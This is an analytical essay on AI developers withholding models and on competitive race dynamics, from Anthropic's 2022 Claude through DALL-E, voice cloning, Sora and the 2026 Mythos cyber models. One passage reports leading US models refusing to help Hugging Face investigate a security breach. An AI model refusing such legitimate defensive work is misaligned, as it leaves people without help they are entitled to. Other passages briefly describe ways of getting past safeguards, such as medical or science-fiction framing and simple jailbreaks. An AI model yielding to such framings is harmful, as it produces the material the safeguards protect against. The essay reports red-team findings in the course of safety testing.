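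People with knowledge of OpenAI told Roose that some executives feared a rival would upstage them by releasing a chatbot before GPT-4 came out. The executives also thought releasing an older model quickly would provide feedback for improving the new one. Staff updated a chatbot that OpenAI had never released, and ChatGPT launched 13 days later.

Roose did not say which rivals OpenAI feared. The journalist Karen Hao, who has written a book about OpenAI, reported that the company hurried partly because it had heard of a chatbot at Anthropic. In a Reuters investigation, carried in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), four people familiar with the matter said that rumors of Anthropic's project reached OpenAI in mid-November, and that Altman then told staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as possible. OpenAI officials had earlier considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside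 GPT-4.

The reports warrant caution because all the witnesses are anonymous, and Roose's sources may include some of the people who later spoke to Reuters. OpenAI declined to comment on Roose's column. The Reuters report came out in June 2026, when the two companies were competing to list their shares first, and people may have been interpreting the events of 2022 in light of the later feud. OpenAI was also developing chat products before it heard about Claude. A team was building a "super-assistant", and co-founder John Schulman was reportedly working separately on a chat interface.

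Still, accounts published more than three years apart agree that the order came in mid-November, that staff had about two weeks, and that fear of a competitor prompted it. Competition very likely brought the launch forward, and Anthropic was probably the competitor OpenAI had most in mind. How much earlier the launch came is least certain, because OpenAI had only considered the March date and might have changed it for another reason. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited until GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, the rumor brought its chatbot forward by 104 days.

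The table doesn't show that Anthropic would have done better to release Claude. It is based on the assumptions that the reports are correct, that the first good public chatbot starts the race no matter who makes it, and that no other company releases one first.

| Anthropic's choice | Who starts the race | When |
|---|---|---|
| Release Claude in August 2022 | Anthropic | August 2022 |
| Withhold Claude, but word gets out (what happened) | OpenAI | 30 November 2022 |
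| Keep Claude completely secret, or never train it | OpenAI | March 2023 |

Withholding Claude delayed the race by three to four months compared with releasing it in August, which fits Amodei's claim that the world gained a few months. But the race started three and a half months sooner than it would have if Anthropic had kept Claude completely secret or never built it. Anthropic may therefore have been right not to release Claude and still have sped up the race by building it.

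The reports describe OpenAI as afraid that a rival was about to launch, and none suggests that OpenAI knew Anthropic had decided to wait. OpenAI may have gained users because Claude was not on the market, but its motive was closer to self-defense than to exploiting a cautious rival.

Secrecy was part of the problem, as Fudenberg and Koh's models would predict. Anthropic could have announced in summer 2022 that it had a chatbot and would not be first to release one. That might have reassured OpenAI or shown it that the market was open. The announcement would also have drawn attention to the chatbot's capability, which Anthropic wanted to avoid.

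### What the delay cost Anthropic

Amodei told Kamath that the decision was "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that". Two months after its launch, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users, and OpenAI had started selling a $20 monthly subscription.

Anthropic could not have been sure of winning all those users or of being able to serve them. ChatGPT was getting about five million visits a day, and Altman put the computing cost of an average conversation at "single-digit cents". If each visit was one conversation, that comes to roughly $18 million to $164 million a year. Anthropic could have paid this for a while out of the $580 million it had just raised. But even OpenAI, with about 375 employees to Anthropic's 50, often lacked the computing capacity to keep ChatGPT running.

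Anthropic's delay after ChatGPT's launch also complicates Amodei's claim. By his account, Anthropic was free to release Claude from 30 November, but it did not formally introduce the model until March. OpenAI had taken only 13 days to turn an old chatbot into a product. Anthropic may have spent the extra time on safety testing, or it may not have had a product ready. If the product was not ready, some of the ground Anthropic lost in the consumer market was not due to its decision to hold back.

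When Anthropic released Claude, it reached people largely through other companies' products. Early partners included the workspace software company Notion, the question-and-answer site Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Singh argues that this got around ChatGPT's head start, since someone already using Notion could try Claude without choosing a chatbot. Anthropic later focused on business customers.

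According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic took about three years to catch up with OpenAI, then pulled ahead in late 2025 after a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reports that the company was worth $183 billion in December 2025, when Amodei thought its revenue would most likely pass OpenAI's within a year. By June 2026 its valuation had passed OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. In November it priced its initial public offering at $83 a share, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion.

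Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, about 29 times everything the company raised in the spring of 2022. Comparisons with OpenAI need care, because Anthropic counts the full amount customers pay for its services, including the part that goes to partners such as Amazon and Google. OpenAI counts only what is left after paying Microsoft, and it has told investors that Anthropic's method overstates revenue by billions of dollars.

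Even with a large correction, the delay plainly did not do the lasting damage to the company as a whole that race models predict. If there was a lasting loss, it is in consumer chatbots, from which OpenAI still gets much of its revenue. Anthropic might have been even bigger if it had launched first. Losing the consumer market may also have helped it by pushing it toward business customers sooner. Neither possibility can be checked, and one startup's recovery is weak evidence of how often others would recover.

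### Why Anthropic stopped waiting

By Amodei's account, Anthropic held Claude back to avoid starting a race, and the restraint ended because it had no purpose once the race had started. At least in hindsight, the restraint was conditional on there being no race, so its end only partly supports the prediction that cautious developers give in to competition.

One of Anthropic's reasons for waiting still applied. It had said it did not want to speed up progress in AI, and another strong chatbot could add to the pressure on other developers. In *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, Sarah Myers West, who runs the policy research group AI Now Institute, described the competition after ChatGPT as "a race to the bottom". But by the end of March 2023 the public could use ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Bard, so keeping Claude private would probably have protected very few people.

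Money is the other likely explanation. Anthropic lost its biggest backer when FTX collapsed, 19 days before ChatGPT came out. By early February 2023 Anthropic was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million, and having a product people can use helps a company raise that much. In *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, an online discussion of the March statement, one reader asked what deploying Claude would achieve apart from intensifying the race, and wanted Anthropic to say so if the aim was to pay for research. Another recalled that Claude's first limited deployment came about two months after the FTX bankruptcy and a month before Google invested.

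The dates fit the financial explanation and Amodei's equally well, and both may be true. Anthropic's statement offers some support for a mixed motive. The company argued that too much caution would leave safety researchers working on systems far behind the frontier, and keeping up was expensive.

### The quarrel over Claude 3

The 2022 delay encouraged a belief that Anthropic had a general rule against advancing the frontier, and some of Amodei's statements suggested one. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, he said Anthropic should not race ahead or build much bigger models than other organizations, and should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In 2023 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration around ChatGPT, though it had done a lot to stay on the frontier afterwards.

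Some people understood Amodei to mean something more specific. A writer who discussed the subject with him in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, thought afterward that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only its second-best ones, and would wait for others to go first. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, also believed the company had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier. The first two generations of Claude fit such a rule, since Claude 2 was weaker than GPT-4.

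In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and presented it as better than its competitors. Critics said that either this was untrue or Anthropic was now pushing the frontier, and that it had misled people either way. They also cited a leaked investor presentation in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. *What could be more topical on the EAF* makes the fullest version of the complaint. It argues that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that the company would hold back, and that the company then released models it said advanced the frontier, without clearly admitting that the policy had changed.

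Anthropic's defenders replied that no such policy had existed. One employee said colleagues had talked about thinking carefully before each release, but only as a general strategy, never as a commitment. Others noted that Claude 3 was much better than the original GPT-4, by then a year old, only on a test of difficult science questions, and scored below a newer version of GPT-4. Anthropic had also published a safety policy in September 2023 that tied the pace of its work to its own safety measures and did not require it to stay behind competitors.

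Some of the apparent contradictions can be explained, since a company could aim to be far ahead in private, as its investors heard, and still release only its second-best model. That would be an odd plan to pitch to investors, though, because the company would be deliberately offering customers an inferior product.

Critics have not produced a written promise, so the charge that Anthropic broke one is unproven. They have a stronger case that it left a useful misunderstanding uncorrected. People who had spoken with Amodei separately came away with much the same idea, and the company stood to gain, because engineers worried about AI risk were more willing to join a laboratory they thought was not racing. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how common the idea had been inside the company in 2022. Because nobody had written the rule down, outsiders cannot tell when it stopped guiding Anthropic's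 releases, or whether a competitor's progress was the reason.

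## Image, voice and video generators held back from 2022 to 2024

Google and Anthropic kept their chatbots private when the public had nothing comparable to use. Developers of image, voice and video generators held models back under more varied conditions. In some cases a rival's product appeared months later, while in others a startup was already selling much the same thing. In the latter cases, the developer's restraint does not explain how the startup entered the market.

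### DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI first gave DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. From April 2022 it admitted about 1,000 people a week, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Everyone else joined a waiting list. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) reported that the company attributed the slow rollout to concerns about misuse. In May Google announced a similar generator, Imagen, but released neither the model nor a public demonstration, citing possible misuse and biases in the training data.

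Stability AI, a startup, was much more open with its own generator, Stable Diffusion. ActuIA reported that more than 10,000 people tested the model through the chat service Discord. On 10 August, Stability AI announced access for about 1,000 researchers, and on 22 August it released the weights to everyone. The weights also leaked, but this can't have brought public access forward by much, since the two steps were only 12 days apart. The model needed about 7 gigabytes of graphics memory, so people could run it on a good home computer.

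Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits a team led by Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich, who built on research they had published in December 2021. That was four months before DALL-E 2's preview, so Stable Diffusion did not begin as a response to OpenAI's waiting list. The model also relied on CLIP, a program for matching text to images that OpenAI had released openly. OpenAI held back a product after giving away research that a competitor could use, as Google had done with the transformer.

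OpenAI dropped the waiting list on 28 September, 37 days after Stable Diffusion's public release. The timing suggests that competition forced the decision, but OpenAI's announcement named no competitor and gave better safety systems as the reason, including stronger filters against sexual and violent images and new ways of detecting misuse. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* does not mention OpenAI.

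OpenAI had also made its biggest change before Stable Diffusion came out. On 20 July, it announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it would invite a million people over the coming weeks and sell them extra credits. At the spring rate of 1,000 a week, admitting that many would have taken about 19 years. Competition may also have influenced the July decision, because another image generator, Midjourney, had opened to the public earlier that month. Stable Diffusion may have led OpenAI to end the waiting list some weeks sooner, but OpenAI was already widening access.

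It is also doubtful that Stability AI gained much from the waiting list for DALL-E 2. A week after Stable Diffusion's release, Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing". That difference would have remained even if OpenAI had let everyone use DALL-E 2 in April, because OpenAI would still have kept the weights. Some people on the waiting list must have tried Stable Diffusion instead, but its main attraction was that they could download and alter it.

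DALL-E kept growing while it competed with Stable Diffusion, which was free. In late September 2022, OpenAI reported more than 1.5 million users and 2 million images a day. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported more than 3 million users and 4 million images a day. DALL-E might have grown faster without Stable Diffusion, but its use still doubled.

Stability AI gained a great deal at first. It raised $101 million in October 2022, according to TokenizedHQ. But its license let other companies sell services based on Stable Diffusion without sharing the revenue. In March 2024 its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, resigned, and Rombach and other researchers behind the model left. Several of the researchers then founded a competitor, Black Forest Labs. Stability AI had given away the product that put it ahead, so its case doesn't fit the usual assumption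 in race models that the winner keeps the prize.

Google kept Imagen from general use after Stable Diffusion came out, and began offering a version to cloud customers in 2023. ChatGPT's release, by contrast, later seemed to end Google's restraint on chatbots at once. Image generation was much less of a threat to Google's search business than chatbots were.

### Voice cloning

In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI held back the ability to copy any voice a customer chose, but released other uses of the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) says the model powered ChatGPT's voice feature from September 2023 and six preset voices for software developers from that November. OpenAI hired professional actors for these voices.

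OpenAI publicly disclosed its ability to copy voices on 29 March 2024 in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*. A few partners were already testing it, including doctors who had recreated the voice of a young patient with a brain tumor. OpenAI said the risks of imitating real people were especially serious in an election year. It wanted any wide release to include a check that the original speaker had agreed, and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to copy.

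Startups were already selling voice cloning when OpenAI announced that it was holding back its own tool (Fortune, 2024). One of them, ElevenLabs, had opened its service to the public 14 months earlier, in January 2023, so OpenAI's announcement did not prompt it to enter the market.

However, OpenAI had its own model before ElevenLabs opened. If OpenAI had sold voice cloning from the start, ElevenLabs would have faced a much larger competitor while it was looking for its first customers. If ElevenLabs exploited OpenAI's restraint, it probably did so in 2023, when it could not have known that OpenAI was holding a model back. How much it gained is uncertain, because OpenAI's first version was an internal prototype and may not have been good enough to sell. When OpenAI later launched a new voice model for businesses, VentureBeat wrote that it still had to compete with companies like ElevenLabs.

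Microsoft and Meta held back voice models during the same period. Microsoft presented VALL-E, which could imitate a voice from a three-second sample, in January 2023, and Meta presented Voicebox that June. Both companies published papers and sample recordings but kept the models private, and they acknowledged the danger of misuse. In 2024 Microsoft still had no plans to put VALL-E's successor into a product. Like Google with its chatbots, both companies had reputations to protect, and they left most of the early market to startups with less reputation at risk.

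Competition did not make OpenAI give up its restraint quickly. More than a year after OpenAI announced Voice Engine, BGR noted that it was still unreleased. In December 2025 OpenAI announced broader access to a service called Custom Voices, but *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) said only eligible customers could use it. Custom Voices may run on a newer model than Voice Engine, but it offers the ability OpenAI had withheld.

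OpenAI's instructions for developers now require two recordings from the same person to copy a voice, one of the speaker reading a set sentence giving consent and one to serve as the sample. This closely matches the consent check that OpenAI asked for in 2024. In the race models, a developer abandons its conditions when a competitor is already selling the product, but OpenAI kept this one. OpenAI lost fairly little by waiting, though, because it could sell its preset voices in the meantime.

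### Sora and Kling

OpenAI previewed its video generator Sora in February 2024 and released it on 9 December. Safety was only one cause of the delay. In March, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said the company needed to cut the computing power Sora used, and that the risk of election misinformation would affect its launch plans, according to Fortune (2024). Kevin Weil, another OpenAI executive, later cited model quality, safety and impersonation, and a shortage of computing capacity, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO*. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) describes the released version as much faster than the February one, which supports the view that computing demands contributed to the delay.

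OpenAI used the time for safety work. The *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that more than 300 early users made over 500,000 requests in nine months. Outside testers in nine countries tried to get past the safeguards. They found, for example, that requests with a medical or science fiction setting could produce sexual material, and OpenAI added protections against this.

Those testers had worked with a version without safeguards early in the year but did not start testing the product with them until September, so it is unlikely that OpenAI had a finished product waiting through the spring and summer. Even at launch, OpenAI did not let most users depict people, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024).

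Limits on access were also hard to enforce. In November some of the artists testing Sora leaked access to the public, complaining that OpenAI was using them as unpaid testers and for publicity, according to Quartz. OpenAI could stop the leak because the model ran on its own servers. Stability AI could not have done the same with Stable Diffusion.

The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou unveiled a competing generator, Kling, on 6 June 2024, about four months after Sora's preview. Caixin's *Kuaishou Unveils a Rival to Sora That Produces Video From Text* (2024) described it as the latest Chinese entrant in a race to rival Sora, using similar technology. At first, people needed an invitation and one of Kuaishou's apps (TechNode, 2024). A web version followed in July, but users still needed a Chinese phone number (The Decoder, 2024). Kuaishou then opened Kling to anyone worldwide with an email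 address.

Kling benefited from Sora's absence. Yang (2024), who tried Kling in June, called it the first video generator of its type that the public could test freely, and contrasted it with Sora, which remained closed. KrASIA's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI video generator launches globally to challenge OpenAI’s Sora* drew the same contrast when Kling opened worldwide. Kuaishou also encouraged the comparison. VentureBeat reported that the company had posted an imitation of "air head", one of the first films that outside artists made with Sora.

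That film is the best evidence in any of these cases that a rival deliberately took advantage of a product people could not yet use. OpenAI had helped its competitors by previewing Sora so early, which showed them that such videos were possible and gave them an audience that wanted to make some. If OpenAI had kept quiet until December, Kuaishou would have had less to copy and less public interest to draw on. But nothing shows that Kuaishou launched Kling sooner because Sora was unavailable, and it might have released Kling in June anyway.

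Kling had 100 million users by June 2026, according to the Chinese news service 财联社's *可灵AI拟启动港股上市，融资至少10亿美元* (2026), and investors valued it above Kuaishou itself. *Kuaishou files for US$3 billion Kling AI funding round in Hong Kong* (Jiang, 2026) described Kling's funding round as the largest ever for a company making AI video models.

Little of this can be traced to Sora's delay in 2024. OpenAI entered the market that December and released a stronger version, Sora 2, in September 2025. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI shut Sora down in spring 2026 because Sora used too much computing power. Google and xAI carried on with video, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. Kling's users increased by about two thirds in the first half of 2026, and it may have gained more from OpenAI's departure than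 from OpenAI's caution.

### How the lags compare

| Withheld tool | When the developer announced it | Comparable product open to the public | Lag after announcement | What the developer did later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Over four months | Opened to all in September 2022 |
| Imagen | May 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Three months | Offered to cloud customers in 2023 |
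| VALL-E | January 2023 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | Less than a month | No known public release |
| Voicebox | June 2023 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | None | No known public release |
| Voice Engine | March 2024 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | None | Similar service for eligible customers |
| Sora | February 2024 | Kling, June 2024 | About four months | Released in December 2024 |

The image and video lags are shorter than the roughly six months that the public waited for a good copy of GPT-2. They are also too short for a competitor to have started from nothing. Stability AI's partners certainly had earlier work to build on, and Kuaishou probably did too.

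The lag is also a poor predictor of how long a developer will keep waiting. OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 about five weeks after Stable Diffusion came out, but took six months to release Sora after Kling appeared, and withheld voice cloning for years while others sold it. If restraint ended only because of competition, OpenAI should have released voice cloning first. The cost of running each model and the difficulty of making it safe seem to have mattered at least as much as competition.

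### Harms from the tools that were available

Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received automated calls in which an AI-generated voice imitated President Joe Biden. Only a few partners had access to OpenAI's Voice Engine at the time, so the caller almost certainly used another tool, and OpenAI's restraint did not prevent the calls. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* noted that the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal in February. The rule applied regardless of which software a caller used.

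ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) warned before the public release that Stable Diffusion lacked DALL-E 2's filters against images of public figures and highly toxic content. Stability AI included a safety filter by default, but users could adjust it. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove images of child sexual abuse, reported that offenders were producing such images with freely available AI models. OpenAI's filters could block these requests on its own service, but not on other models that people ran on their own computers.

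A developer can still avoid adding to the harm, and its restraint matters more when its tool is better or easier to use than the alternatives. Offering voice cloning through ChatGPT, with its huge audience, would have introduced it to many people who had never looked for it. OpenAI also used the Voice Engine preview to urge banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. Doing so would protect customers against every cloning tool, including those OpenAI did not control.

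## Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026: four months of limited access

Anthropic had more to lose by holding back its Mythos models in 2026 than OpenAI had with voice cloning, because it believed it was months ahead of its rivals. According to Amodei's account, reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic first had models of this class in February and limited access to a small group of partners working on cyber defense until June, when it made the models generally available with stronger safeguards.

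Anthropic said it limited access for computer security reasons. An exploit is a working method of attacking software through a flaw in it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability and wanted defenders to find flaws before attackers had such a tool.

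Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, along with a partner program, Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, a direct rival. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that Anthropic had announced no plans for a commercial release at that stage.

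On 9 June Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 to the public, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese news report. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, but had safeguards that blocked or limited its help with risky tasks. Anthropic removed some of those safeguards from Mythos 5 and gave only partners access to it.

Anthropic's restraint probably lasted less than four months. Five to nine weeks passed between February and the April announcement, and any developer needs some of that time to test a new model and prepare its launch. OpenAI took about seven months to do this with GPT-4. The nine weeks from 7 April to 9 June are easier to attribute to caution, because Anthropic already had a model good enough to give to paying partners.

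### The government's order in June

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to comply. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's 30 June announcement that the department had lifted the controls. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers began to regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

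Anthropic had no choice about those 19 days, so they were not unilateral restraint. Like Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT, the directive left competitors free to sell. Anthropic said officials had acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It considered the technique narrow and believed it would also work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls.

Anthropic's caution may still have helped to provoke the order. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," he wrote. If he is right, publicizing a danger can harm a developer more than the delay does.

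Other observers saw the order as political punishment. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. The order gave no details of the security concern, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic's own warnings mattered.

### When rivals caught up

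The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

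OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month and also completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. By then AISI had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to conclude much from that difference. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

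The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of which involve building exploits, into a single index. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that the version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. This put Anthropic about four or five months of normal progress ahead of OpenAI in April, although the uncertainty is large (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5). Some early comparisons found the two models level because they used an older version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

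The lead did not last long. On 23 June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that an improved version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's specialized model, outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. These benchmark results are weaker evidence than AISI's simulations, because the best models were by then scoring close to the maximum on several standard tests.

Google's progress is harder to date. Its Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, scored 0% on a test of complete attacks, and Mythos Preview later scored 29.2%, according to figures Epoch AI collected. By late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was close to Anthropic's best models in coding. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares them but gives no cybersecurity score for Gemini 4 Carbon. As a Glasswing partner, Google could meanwhile use Mythos Preview.

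The Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, announced its GLM-5.3 model on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" and gave GLM-5.3 as their example. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

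Other results put GLM-5.3 further behind. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures, which show the model roughly matching Mythos 5 on a test involving known flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but well behind at developing exploits (54.4% to 78.0%). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3's score on Epoch AI's index matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

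Anthropic had reasons both to overstate and to understate how close GLM-5.3 came to its Mythos models. A near match would support its warning that dangerous abilities spread quickly, but admitting that a free model came close to an expensive one could hurt sales. GLM-5.3 probably came close to the first Mythos model on some tasks but remained behind Mythos 5.

| Rival model | Date | Time since February | Time since 9 June | How close it came |
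|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | About two months | Came out earlier | Level with the first version AISI tested, behind the second |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, improved | By 23 June | Four to five months | Two weeks | Ahead of Mythos 5 on key benchmarks |
| GLM-5.3, announcement | 14 August | Five and a half to six and a half months | 66 days | Near Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test |
| GLM-5.3, weights | About 28 August | Six to seven months | About 80 days | Same model |

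The lags from February overstate how far behind rivals were, because they run from the month Anthropic first had its model in-house to the dates other companies announced or released theirs. OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 for some time before April, and Z.ai must have had GLM-5.3 before August.

The lag also depends on which skill is measured. In June, SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that the previous Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, was already roughly as good as Mythos at targeted searches for flaws. On broader tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. AISI found the same on short tasks, but found GLM-5.2 closer to a Claude model from November 2025 on long simulated attacks.

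Developers have less time than they once did to give defenders a head start. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

### Whether rivals used the gap

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 too soon after the Mythos announcement to have trained it in response. OpenAI could still have won customers who would have preferred a Mythos model, since anyone could use GPT-5.5 between April and June, but nobody has published an estimate of how many. Anthropic kept selling its Opus models throughout, so it was better placed than in 2022, when it had nothing on the market.

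Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai marketed GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access to Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. Fable 5 was already public by then, so Z.ai was exploiting the continuing limits on cyber abilities rather than the four-month delay.

Those limits sent at least one user to a competitor. The AI company Hugging Face needed help investigating a security breach, but leading US models refused because of their safeguards. It turned to GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

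Rivals also took some of the same precautions as Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic make organizations register before they can use the models most capable of building exploits. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 and tested it for only two weeks before publishing the weights. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. OpenAI and Z.ai might have taken these steps without Anthropic's example, but neither responded to a cautious competitor by dropping all precautions, the response that the most pessimistic race models would predict.

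### What the delay cost Anthropic

In October Amodei listed the Mythos delay among nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. The dates support his claim for cyber skills. Anthropic was perhaps four or five months ahead of OpenAI in April, but much of that lead had probably gone by 23 June, when the public had been able to use Fable 5 for three days.

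However, as with GPT-2, holding back a finished model did not slow the developer's research. Anthropic could use Mythos in-house from February, and OpenAI would probably have improved its own models at about the same rate whatever Anthropic released. An earlier launch might even have made OpenAI move faster. Anthropic gave up the chance to sell a clearly better model while its lead lasted, which is a smaller loss than falling behind in the technology.

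Amodei gave no figure for the lost revenue, as 凤凰网 pointed out, but the loss did not deter investors. In mid-June, Kahn cited a recent funding round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Some investors may have been paying for Mythos itself, since Anthropic had publicized its capabilities.

Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which began on the day Fable 5 returned. These figures rule out serious damage to the company, but they can't show what it would have earned with an April launch. A few months of extra sales could have been worth billions of dollars, and growth that fast would make them hard to detect.

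The model rankings also show no lasting loss, with Anthropic still slightly ahead late in the year. After GLM-5.3 came out, KrASIA reported that Fable 5 ranked first and GLM-5.3 second on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects. In Anthropic's own comparison on a later version of that test, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 61.2%. Google's model was ahead on business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%.

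### What defenders did with the time

According to Fasano and colleagues, Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In a separate count, Epoch AI found that serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers but said it had found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

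Defenders may not have needed Mythos for this. Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of computing, and OpenAI had its own security program, Daybreak. Epoch AI suggests that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on the search. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognize several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

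The model found one minor vulnerability in curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the tools the project had used before. Because those tools had already searched curl thoroughly, the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform on neglected software, where there is more left to find.

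Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix, so the count of 10,000 overstates how much safer software became by June. But defenders had longer than that, almost five months from 7 April until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, with a model whose full cyber abilities the public could not use. More than half of that time came after Fable 5's launch, when Anthropic's continuing limits on Mythos, rather than the delay, kept those abilities from the public.

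By 6 October nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whose analysis Blanco summarizes. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. As with GPT-2, the absence of known harm has more than one possible explanation. For example, defenders may have fixed the most dangerous flaws in time.

### Publicity, computing power and other motives

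Skeptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to advertise its model. The tests by AISI and Epoch AI largely refute the claim of exaggeration, at least about the model's ability to build exploits. Publicity may still have been a motive, because even an accurate warning about a powerful product is good advertising for it.

The timing of the June launch raises a similar doubt, because a company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to put its best product on the market. Stan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* that within six months Anthropic called for an industry-wide slowdown, released the model it had been withholding and filed to go public. It filed confidentially in early June, around the time of the Fable 5 launch.

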